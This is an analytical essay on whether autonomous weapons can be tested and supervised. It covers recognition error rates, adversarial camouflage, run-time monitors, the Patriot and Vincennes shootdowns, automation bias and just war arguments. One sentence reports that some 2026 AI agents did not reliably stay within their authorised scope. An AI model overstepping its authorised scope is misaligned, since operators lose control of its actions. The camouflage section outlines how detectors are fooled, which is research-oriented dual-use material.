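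The same recogniser would look excellent on a test range. With 500 radars and 500 other objects, it would nominate 475 radars and 5 other objects, and 99 per cent of its nominations would be right. In general, the share of correct nominations is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the proportion of candidates that are radars, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Tests on a range can measure d and f, but r depends on where and when someone uses the weapon.

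An officer can raise r by searching a smaller area. Suppose intelligence indicates that nine of the ten radars are in one quarter of the area, which also contains 241 other objects. Engineers can instead lower f by making the target profile stricter, but the weapon then detects fewer radars. In the table, the stricter profile is assumed to detect 80 per cent of radars and have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

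| Search | Radars present | Other objects | Correct nominations | False nominations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, original profile | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| One quarter, original profile | 9 | 241 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 78% |
| Whole area, stricter profile | 10 | 990 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 89% |
| One quarter, stricter profile | 9 | 241 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 97% |
| Whole area, original profile, nine radars gone | 1 | 990 | 0.95 | 9.9 | 9% |

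Together the two restrictions remove nearly all the false nominations and about a quarter of the correct ones. The last row shows the dangerous case, in which nine radars drive away before the munition arrives. Its recogniser works as well as before, but 91 per cent of its nominations are wrong. If all ten radars leave, every nomination is wrong. The munition has one warhead, so at most one of these errors becomes an attack, and the harm depends on what the object is, such as an empty tractor or a full bus.

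Winkler and colleagues describe a real case in which the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. It was the first positive result from a screening programme for such disorders, which had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns. The disorder affects roughly 1 newborn in 250,000, and the researchers calculated that the girl had only about a 5 per cent chance of having it, despite the programme's clean record.

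### Recognition in changed conditions

The calculation above keeps the detection and false-alarm rates fixed, but both rates also change with the surroundings. Shaya tested this on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. A network trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, correctly classified 96.8 per cent of further images from those scenes. Its accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent on images from a factory district, a city and woodland. When Shaya removed the background in both training and testing, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background accounted for only a small part of the fall.

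More radar training data did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it scored only 16.8 per cent on the new scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the images, also found no single method that worked under all the changes in imaging conditions.

The angle from which the radar looks down also affects accuracy. Shaya trained networks on some angles and tested them on others, using the same number of training images each time. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. In another experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and 10 did not. When the nearest training images of those 10 were 45 degrees away, the network identified only 9 per cent of them correctly and classified 89.5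 per cent as one of the other 30 types. It had no "unknown" category, and its accuracy on the 30 types was high enough that a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

These figures come from one researcher's preprint and do not measure any weapon's error rate. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a missile launcher from a bus, and confusing two makes of car would not matter to an attacker. But it is worrying that a network that must choose a known type may give an unfamiliar tractor a military label if its library holds many military vehicles and few civilian ones. As a simple precaution, Shaya suggests calculating how far the current angle is from that of the nearest library image and passing doubtful cases to an analyst. A munition with no link to an analyst would have to break off the attack in such cases.

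The 3/n rule does not hold in such cases because it assumes that the trials are random draws from the conditions the weapon will meet. Thirty thousand trials without a failure over sandstone are little evidence of how the weapon will behave in a city. Testers sometimes respond by concentrating on difficult scenarios, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this leaves the remaining risk unknown because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such faults does little for ordinary users, but in war an enemy who discovers one can trigger it repeatedly.

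### Camouflage and decoys

Researchers create adversarial camouflage by painting a pattern on a simulated vehicle, calculating which changes would lower a detector's score, and repeating this from many viewpoints before printing the result. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes patterns optimised against one detector, YOLOv3, and then tested on others whose inner workings the method did not use. Testing on other detectors is realistic because an enemy will rarely have a copy of the weapon's software. The test images showed the simulated vehicle at two-degree steps through a full circle, and the physical trials used printed patterns on 1:24 scale models.

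*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 model vehicle, photographed from various angles and distances, succeeded in 65.7 to 72.8 per cent of attempts, depending on the family of detector. It had done better in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones, so the gap between simulation and reality affects attackers as well as testers. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to defeat detectors on drones while blending into its surroundings for a human observer, and reports significantly lower detection rates across eight detectors. An operator watching the video feed might therefore also miss a person the detector missed.

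None of these experiments used a military seeker, and a weapon that combines a camera with radar or heat sensing would be harder to fool. Successful camouflage also mostly causes missed targets, which is more a military problem than a danger to civilians. It does endanger civilians if the software is supposed to call off attacks when it detects bystanders, because failing to detect a person then leads to an attack that should have been called off.

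Decoys work in the opposite direction. A defender could place a cheap transmitter beside a warehouse and have it copy an air-defence radar's signal. A munition that matches signals against its library would dive at the warehouse, working as designed, and an ordinary reliability test would count the match as a success. Testers can hire a team to look for such tricks, and the Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing. Any trick that works reveals a real weakness, but if none works, testers can't apply the 3/n rule, because neither the team nor the enemy chooses its tricks at random.

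### Proofs and run-time monitors

Formal verification proves mathematically that software has a stated property for every input in a given range, without relying on a sample. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues applied it to experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 processing units and only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. The researchers proved several properties and found inputs that violated others.

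This approach is hard to apply to target recognition. A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels gives the recogniser 16,384 inputs, but the greater difficulty is defining the target. Katz and colleagues could define "far away" as a number, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a bus. Engineers can instead try to prove that small changes to an image leave its classification the same, but a camouflage pattern or a new background changes the pixels far more than such proofs usually allow. Proofs are better suited to the simpler software around the recogniser, such as the code that enforces a time limit.

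A run-time monitor checks the system while it operates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a design in which one part of a self-driving car proposes an action, a second part checks it, and the car switches to a safer fallback if the check fails. In the munition, the recogniser would propose an attack, and the fallback might be to crash on empty ground. If the monitor blocked 90 per cent of false nominations and 5 per cent of correct ones, the whole-area search with the original profile would produce about 9 correct nominations and 1 false one. This assumes that the monitor does not fail on the same objects as the recogniser.

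A monitor of this kind is also a classifier, and it can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. Salako and Muhammad illustrate this with a log of 50,000 decisions that contains two errors of each kind. If the log gave only a total of four failures, all four could have been missed interventions, which in a weapon could mean four wrongful attacks. They show that assessors who try to use such coarse records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Scoring the monitor is difficult even with good records. When a car brakes and nothing happens, nobody has seen whether braking was necessary. When a munition attacks, the explosion may likewise destroy the evidence of what the object was.

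### General-purpose models

The evidence so far concerns narrow recognisers, which do one job. Most fielded weapons that use AI use this kind. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can attempt almost any task described in words. Armed forces are buying AI agents for command and control. These systems plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

The reliability of AI agents is hard to measure because there is no fixed set of conditions to sample from. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that high scores on tests of ability do not measure how likely a system is to perform correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, time after time. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95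 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of completing twenty independent steps without an error. Leading developers reported in 2026 that some of their models did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices. It finds that established methods assume that testers can specify what a system should do, that the system stays the same between testing and use, that parts tested separately behave the same way together, and that people can supervise the system. The paper argues that AI agents break these assumptions, so test results "do not warrant the inference from tested to fielded behavior". This argument is about test methods and does not show how often agents fail. It also does not carry over to a narrow recogniser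 with frozen software, which meets at least the assumption that the system stays the same between testing and use.

### Whether bounded tasks and staged testing are enough

Defenders of AI weapons can accept most of this and reply that no weapon needs to work everywhere. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats a reliability claim as valid if it includes a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. A ship's gun that fires only at very fast objects over open sea can meet that standard, because few harmless objects move like an anti-ship missile and testers can vary the relevant speeds, angles and weather. The Department of Defense's guidebook puts the possible combinations of conditions for autonomous systems in the billions or trillions, but a narrow enough task removes most of them.

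Testers can also spread the work over stages. The guidebook recommends methods including repeated testing during development, run-time monitoring, certification for particular tasks and further testing after a weapon enters service. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls for shared, validated simulation tools and early discussions between testers and future users. It adds that failures of uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life from failures of crewed ones, and that adapting test safety rules to this difference would make testing more efficient.

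Early use can provide evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite work on self-driving cars in which a developer first deploys a few vehicles, to limit the harm from any failure, and adds more as safe operation builds confidence. An armed force could start by requiring an operator to approve each target the munition nominates before it attacks. If operators found that 300 independent nominations in a row were all radars, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of nominations were false in those conditions. This would hold only if the operators checked each nomination properly and the enemy kept behaving as before.

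This reply is convincing for the ship's gun and fairly good for a radar-hunting munition over an uninhabited plateau. It is weak for a weapon that has to find fighters' pickup trucks in a town, because no one can specify the operating conditions there well enough to sample them. Even a well-tested weapon may later be used for a different task. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was designed to destroy static targets such as buildings, but which crews later worked out how to use against moving vehicles. If commanders gave an autonomous weapon a new task, its old test results would no longer apply, and no crew would be guiding it and able to notice the difference.

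## Whether human operators can supervise automated weapons

When testing cannot rule out that a munition will mistake a tractor for a radar, the usual safeguard is an operator who approves or vetoes each attack. To do this well, the operator needs some information from outside the system, because an operator who sees only the system's label for a target cannot check whether it is right. The operator also needs time and enough understanding of the system to know when it tends to fail. The operator must also be free to refuse, which is hard if orders or training treat hesitation as a mistake.

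An approval step reduces the share of wrong attacks only if the operator rejects false nominations more often than correct ones. In the earlier example of a search for radars, the software nominated on average 9.5 radars and 9.9 other objects. An operator who approves 95 per cent of each group lets through 9.0 radars and 9.4 other objects, so about half the approvals are still wrong. If the operator instead rejects 80 per cent of the false nominations and 5 per cent of the correct ones, 18 per cent of the approvals are wrong.

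### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.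 The crew acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the US military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew had authority to hold fire but little reason to do so. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British board of inquiry lists this "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

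The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably sufficient on their own to cause the loss of the Tornado, though working safeguards elsewhere might have prevented it. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because the British board named eight contributory factors and concluded that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

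After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

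US Central Command's summary emphasises people's confidence more. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each site's report made the others more certain. The Post writes that the centre ordered the launch. In the passage of the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better.

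Agreement between two radars is strong evidence of a missile only if their errors are independent. Suppose each radar shows a false missile in 1 per cent of cases. If the errors are independent, both radars show one in 0.01 per cent of cases. If the same interference affects both, the figure may be close to 1 per cent, and the second report adds almost no evidence. An operator who doesn't know the cause of the first track cannot tell whether the errors are independent.

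The problem was worse because the sky held far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The crews also fired on two friendly aircraft, which was about one for every 20,000 sorties but two of the eleven engagements. The board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and said it was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly matched to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

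A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 may be a third case. The United States and Kuwait have acknowledged the incident, but accounts of its cause conflict. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports a general consensus that a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot was responsible, while anonymous sources in *The Wall Street Journal* blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

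### The Vincennes and the misread altitude

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and command system that tracks many aircraft at once and records its data. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

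The recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian IFF code. The crew told their captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed. The first mistake arose from a control setting. An operator selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, but kept his IFF query fixed on an area near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Most likely, a military aircraft on the ground answered the query and the operator attributed its code to the airliner.

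The second mistake is harder to explain, because a petty officer repeatedly reported falling altitude when the readout at his station would have shown it rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress distorts new data to fit what they expect. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same readout but passed on the reports without checking them against it.

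The captain, Will Rogers, was also fighting Iranian gunboats. He learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire. He declined to fire when it was 20 miles away because it was giving off no identifiable radar signals, and once it came within about ten miles he had under a minute left to decide. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last one "may have been pivotal", while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it settled the issue, since an aircraft at that height could still attack.

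The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's Aegis command system. Aegis would not necessarily have recognised an airliner; the chairman pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. But the Vincennes crew believed a false account over the system's correct measurements, whereas in the Patriot cases people trusted a false classification by the system. Relying more on the system would therefore have helped on the Vincennes but would not have saved the Tornado.

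In December 2024, during a period of frequent Houthi missile attacks, a US cruiser made a similar identification error. The crew of the USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the strike group's first sign of serious trouble came when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a missile. Someone then told them over the radio to stop shooting. The Gettysburg almost shot down a second jet, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

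### Experiments on trusting and distrusting machines

Experiments can show how often people accept wrong advice, which accident inquiries cannot, because they look only at cases that ended badly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and the others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Many also followed the aid's false instructions even when these contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

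In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' decisions to switch also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence and whether the AI was described as highly tested. The sample represented the general public, however, and none of the participants had trained for years on one system or made the decision under threat of an incoming missile.

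In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants decided whether simulated targets were enemies or civilians and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, which made them considerably less accurate.

Professional training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent, and those with error-free advice scored 85 per cent. Because no group worked without the model, the trial cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the lost benefit of good advice. Medicine is also very different from air defence,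 but the doctors let errors through even without the pressure of an incoming missile.

In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), had people watch an algorithm make forecasts and sometimes err. Those people became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The Air Force showed a similar distrust of Patriot after the second shootdown, when it withdrew the units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. No further missiles came, so the decision did no harm, but nobody could have known that in advance.

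These findings make it hard to predict what adding an operator will do. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An operator is therefore most useful when they have information the weapon lacks, such as when a friendly aircraft is due back.

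Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for tools. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Someone supervising an accurate weapon is also looking for rare errors, because nearly all the targets it selects are correct. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described a Patriot shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

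### Machine-recommended targets in Gaza

The best-known reports of hurried human checks concern software that recommends targets. Such software is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, but the reports are relevant because armed forces often cite human approval as the safeguard for both. The person approving a recommendation also has much the same task whether it appears on an office screen or comes from a munition in flight.

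In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

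The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the conditions of international law and military directives.

Both accounts could be consistent with a 20-second final check, but the more important question is whether analysts had already examined the evidence on the person. If they had, a commander might reasonably confirm their conclusion quickly. If nobody had, a longer check would hardly help if it only confirmed that the target was male, because it could not detect that the software had marked the wrong man. At the reported error rate, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes, and this check would catch only the women among them. Outsiders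 would need the military's records of individual decisions to determine which account is right. The testimony of six officers is serious evidence of how some units worked, but it cannot show how common the practice was.

### What design, training and a slower pace can fix

Some interface faults are easy to correct. The large screens on the Vincennes could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time, so the captain depended on spoken reports. The investigators recommended a change to address each of the two mistakes: an option to display altitude on the screens, and a way to make the IFF query follow a selected aircraft automatically.

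Such corrections are harder to make before an accident. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four cases including Vincennes and Patriot, argues that flaws in software development and military purchasing contribute to accidents usually blamed on crews. It describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Hawley sees the same weakness in Pentagon procurement, where most serious evaluation happens when a design is nearly complete and little time or money is left to change it.

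*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends that designers keep to one design philosophy across upgrades and explain any departure to existing users. Otherwise, an experienced operator may rely on a habit that the new version has made dangerous.

Training has improved, but Hawley doubts it can be enough. After 2003 the Army began to teach Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to query its classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and soldiers still left the job before they became fully proficient. Similar errors continued in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley recommends training on difficult, ambiguous cases instead of rote drills. He also thinks it is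 unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, which suggests that better training would reduce the errors but not eliminate them.

Slowing down gives operators a chance to use what they know. One person can review 180 recommendations an hour at 20 seconds each, but only six at ten minutes each. To give all 180 a ten-minute check, a force would need 30 reviewers. Otherwise, it must accept fewer strikes. Attackers can often make that choice, but a Patriot crew facing a real missile cannot, for the same reasons that limit the time for any abort. Extra time also doesn't ensure a better check. The captain of the Vincennes had several times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but nobody used that time to look at the altitude readout.

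### When limits set in advance may be safer

Some defenders of automation argue that an operator who gives hurried approval adds delay and sometimes a new mistake, but too little judgement to justify either. They say planners with days to think could set the weapon's limits more carefully, and panic would not affect how the weapon applied them. Hawley partly agrees. He thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, and that crews who intervene too closely may be overwhelmed.

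The Vincennes case seems to support the argument. A rule against firing on a climbing aircraft that stays inside an airway and transmits a civilian code would have saved Flight 655. But an enemy who learned of the rule could disguise an attack as a civilian flight, and the investigators considered this a real possibility in the Gulf. Planners would have to decide how much danger to their own ship they would accept to protect airliners, but they could at least make that decision away from combat.

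The Tornado is the counterexample, because people had set the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in advance, without time pressure, and still set them too broadly. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Automating the final decision would have applied the same bad criteria slightly faster. The F/A-18 case involved another weakness. The batteries were in automatic mode only against ballistic missiles, which seemed a sensible limit but gave no protection once the system had labelled a false track as one. A limit on the type of target works only if the classification is right. A boundary or a time limit does not depend on classification, so it would still confine a weapon that had mistaken a jet for a missile.

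Limits set in advance can therefore be trusted more over an empty sea than in a crowded sky, where planners must rely on the weapon to tell friends from enemies. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control for Patriot because it expected future conflicts to combine missile attacks with complex air traffic. A crew might use semi-automatic mode while friendly aircraft are returning and switch to automatic when a mass attack begins. Someone would have to recognise when to switch, and everyone giving orders would have to know which mode was on. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director either did not know or did not remember which mode the system was in.

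## The moral case against weapons that cannot be controlled

Moral objections to uncontrollable weapons are older than autonomous weapons. In an early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war, Brian Orend lists "weapons whose effects cannot be controlled, like biological agents" among the methods that are evil in themselves, along with poison and mass rape. Critics of autonomous weapons make three main moral arguments. The risk argument is that the weapons endanger people who have done nothing to lose their protection from attack. The reasons argument is that anyone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons, and a machine has no reasons. The dignity argument is that a machine that kills people because a sensor reading matches a pattern treats them as objects.

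Only the risk argument depends on a lack of control. The other two would also apply to a machine whose users could foresee, limit and stop everything it did.

### Danger to people who keep their rights

Just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight wars, assumes that everyone has a right not to be killed and that some people forfeit it, for example by posing an unjust threat. Just war theorists disagree about who forfeits it in war. On the traditional view, as described in the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combatants may target one another whatever they are fighting for, but nobody may target civilians. Revisionists reply that combatants with a wrongful aim may not attack anyone, so soldiers who are justly defending their country keep their right not to be killed, as civilians do.

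The risk argument has five steps:

1. People who have not forfeited their right not to be killed keep it in war.
2. It is wrong to expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent, unless one can justify the risk to each of them.
3. Such a justification requires reasonable precautions, such as limiting the danger and being ready to stop it.
4. Someone who releases a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate, limit or stop has not taken those precautions.
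5. It is therefore wrong to release the weapon where it may harm such people.

The fourth step does not apply to every autonomous weapon. An officer who launches a radar-hunting munition does not know which radar it will hit, but has set limits on the munition in advance. The argument is much stronger against a weapon without reliable limits.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the argument but first strengthen it with a point about fairness. A country that sends machines instead of soldiers protects its own people, and may do so by shifting the danger onto the other country's civilians. They compare this to the early days of motoring, using characters from *The Wind in the Willows*. If only Toads own cars, the Rats, Badgers and Moles risk being hit and gain nothing from the driving.

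The second step of the risk argument is open to an obvious objection. Bridges, medicines and cars all kill some people who never agreed to the risk, and a society that forbade every such risk could not function. Philosophers also distinguish between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one infringes that one worker's right to life, but many people think the act is permissible and so does not violate the right. If some accidental killings by autonomous weapons are also permissible infringements, a defender of the risk argument has to show which ones are violations.

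### The comparison with tolerated risk

Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. A bridge has a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be given its value, its cost and who would suffer if it failed. If it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, and building it to withstand one would have wasted resources, nobody is to blame. They argue that autonomous weapons could likewise have a tolerance level that permits some mistakes.

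To decide which mistakes are permissible, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose between policies.

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Raise the risk for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
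| Remove the risk for half | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Quarter everyone's risk | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

A policy that raises the risk for some people saves more lives than one that halves everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the rest. A policy that removes the risk for half the population is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble this policy. The attacker's soldiers would face no danger, and the other side's civilians would face less danger than they would from human soldiers. The civilians could reasonably accept this even if the weapons sometimes killed one of them by mistake.

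They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban". They say the weapons must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, particularly in the air, underwater, in space and in almost uninhabited regions.

This reply shows that it is not always wrong to impose a risk one cannot fully control. But it depends on comparing autonomous weapons with what would have happened without them. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, pointed out that a government without enough public support for a ground invasion might not use force at all if it had no machines to send. He also warned that total casualties could rise even if each conflict caused fewer.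 If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as frequent, civilian deaths would rise by half. Simpson and Müller recognise this problem and treat their two conditions as necessary for just use, but not sufficient.

### Many separate errors or one shared flaw

An average risk can also hide how harm is distributed. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions, each with a 1 per cent chance of striking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the army can expect 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrong strikes. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread around that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The chance of 20 or more wrong strikes is only about 1 in 300.

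Now suppose that the munitions' only errors come from a shared software flaw. There is a 1 per cent chance that conditions on the day will trigger it, and if they do, every munition strikes the wrong target. The average is still 10 wrong strikes, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000, and the standard deviation is about 99.

Suppose autonomous weapons carry out a thousand strikes, each with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. Independent errors would cause about ten wrong strikes, while a flaw shared by all the weapons would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a thousand. A civilian near one of the targets faces the same risk in both cases, so a comparison of individual risks, like Simpson and Müller's, doesn't distinguish between them. There are still good reasons to consider the shared flaw worse. Hospitals that could treat the victims of ten wrong strikes could not cope with those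 of a thousand, and the other side might mistake a thousand wrong strikes for a deliberate massacre and retaliate.

A shared flaw is also harder to discover. An army that carried out 50 such operations would have about a 60 per cent chance of never triggering the flaw, and might conclude that its munitions were perfect. If the errors were independent, it would have seen about 500 wrong strikes and could estimate the error rate fairly accurately. The 1 per cent figure is also doubtful if an enemy can find the flaw and trigger it deliberately.

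Control makes the greatest difference in this case. Suppose the army launches the munitions in 20 waves of 50 and checks the results before each new wave. If conditions have triggered the flaw, the army stops after 50 wrong strikes, which reduces the average number of wrong strikes from 10 to 0.5. The same checks would hardly reduce independent errors, because no single wave would look much worse than the others. The checks help only if the army can find out quickly what it has hit and does not have to launch everything at once.

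### Killing without reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published the reasons argument in 2015. They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. They first argued that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a complete list of rules, so nobody can program it into a machine. They drew on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that seems wrong.

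John Danaher replies, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), that machine learning doesn't require anyone to write the rules down, because a machine can infer patterns from examples of good decisions. He thinks it unwise to rest a ban on claims about what AI could never do. But Purves and his co-authors have a second argument, which would apply even if a machine always made the decision a good person would make:

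1. Anyone who decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, or an ability to treat something as a reason.
3. Machines have neither.
4. A machine that decides whom to kill therefore cannot do so for the right reasons.
5. There is therefore a moral objection to giving it that decision.

They support the first premise with the example of a racist who enlists in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He obeys every law and kills only enemy combatants. His victims are the same people a good soldier would have killed, yet most people would be uneasy about sending him. They also imagine a sociopath who fights lawfully but is unmoved by moral considerations. He resembles a machine more than the racist does, since neither he nor a machine feels hatred.

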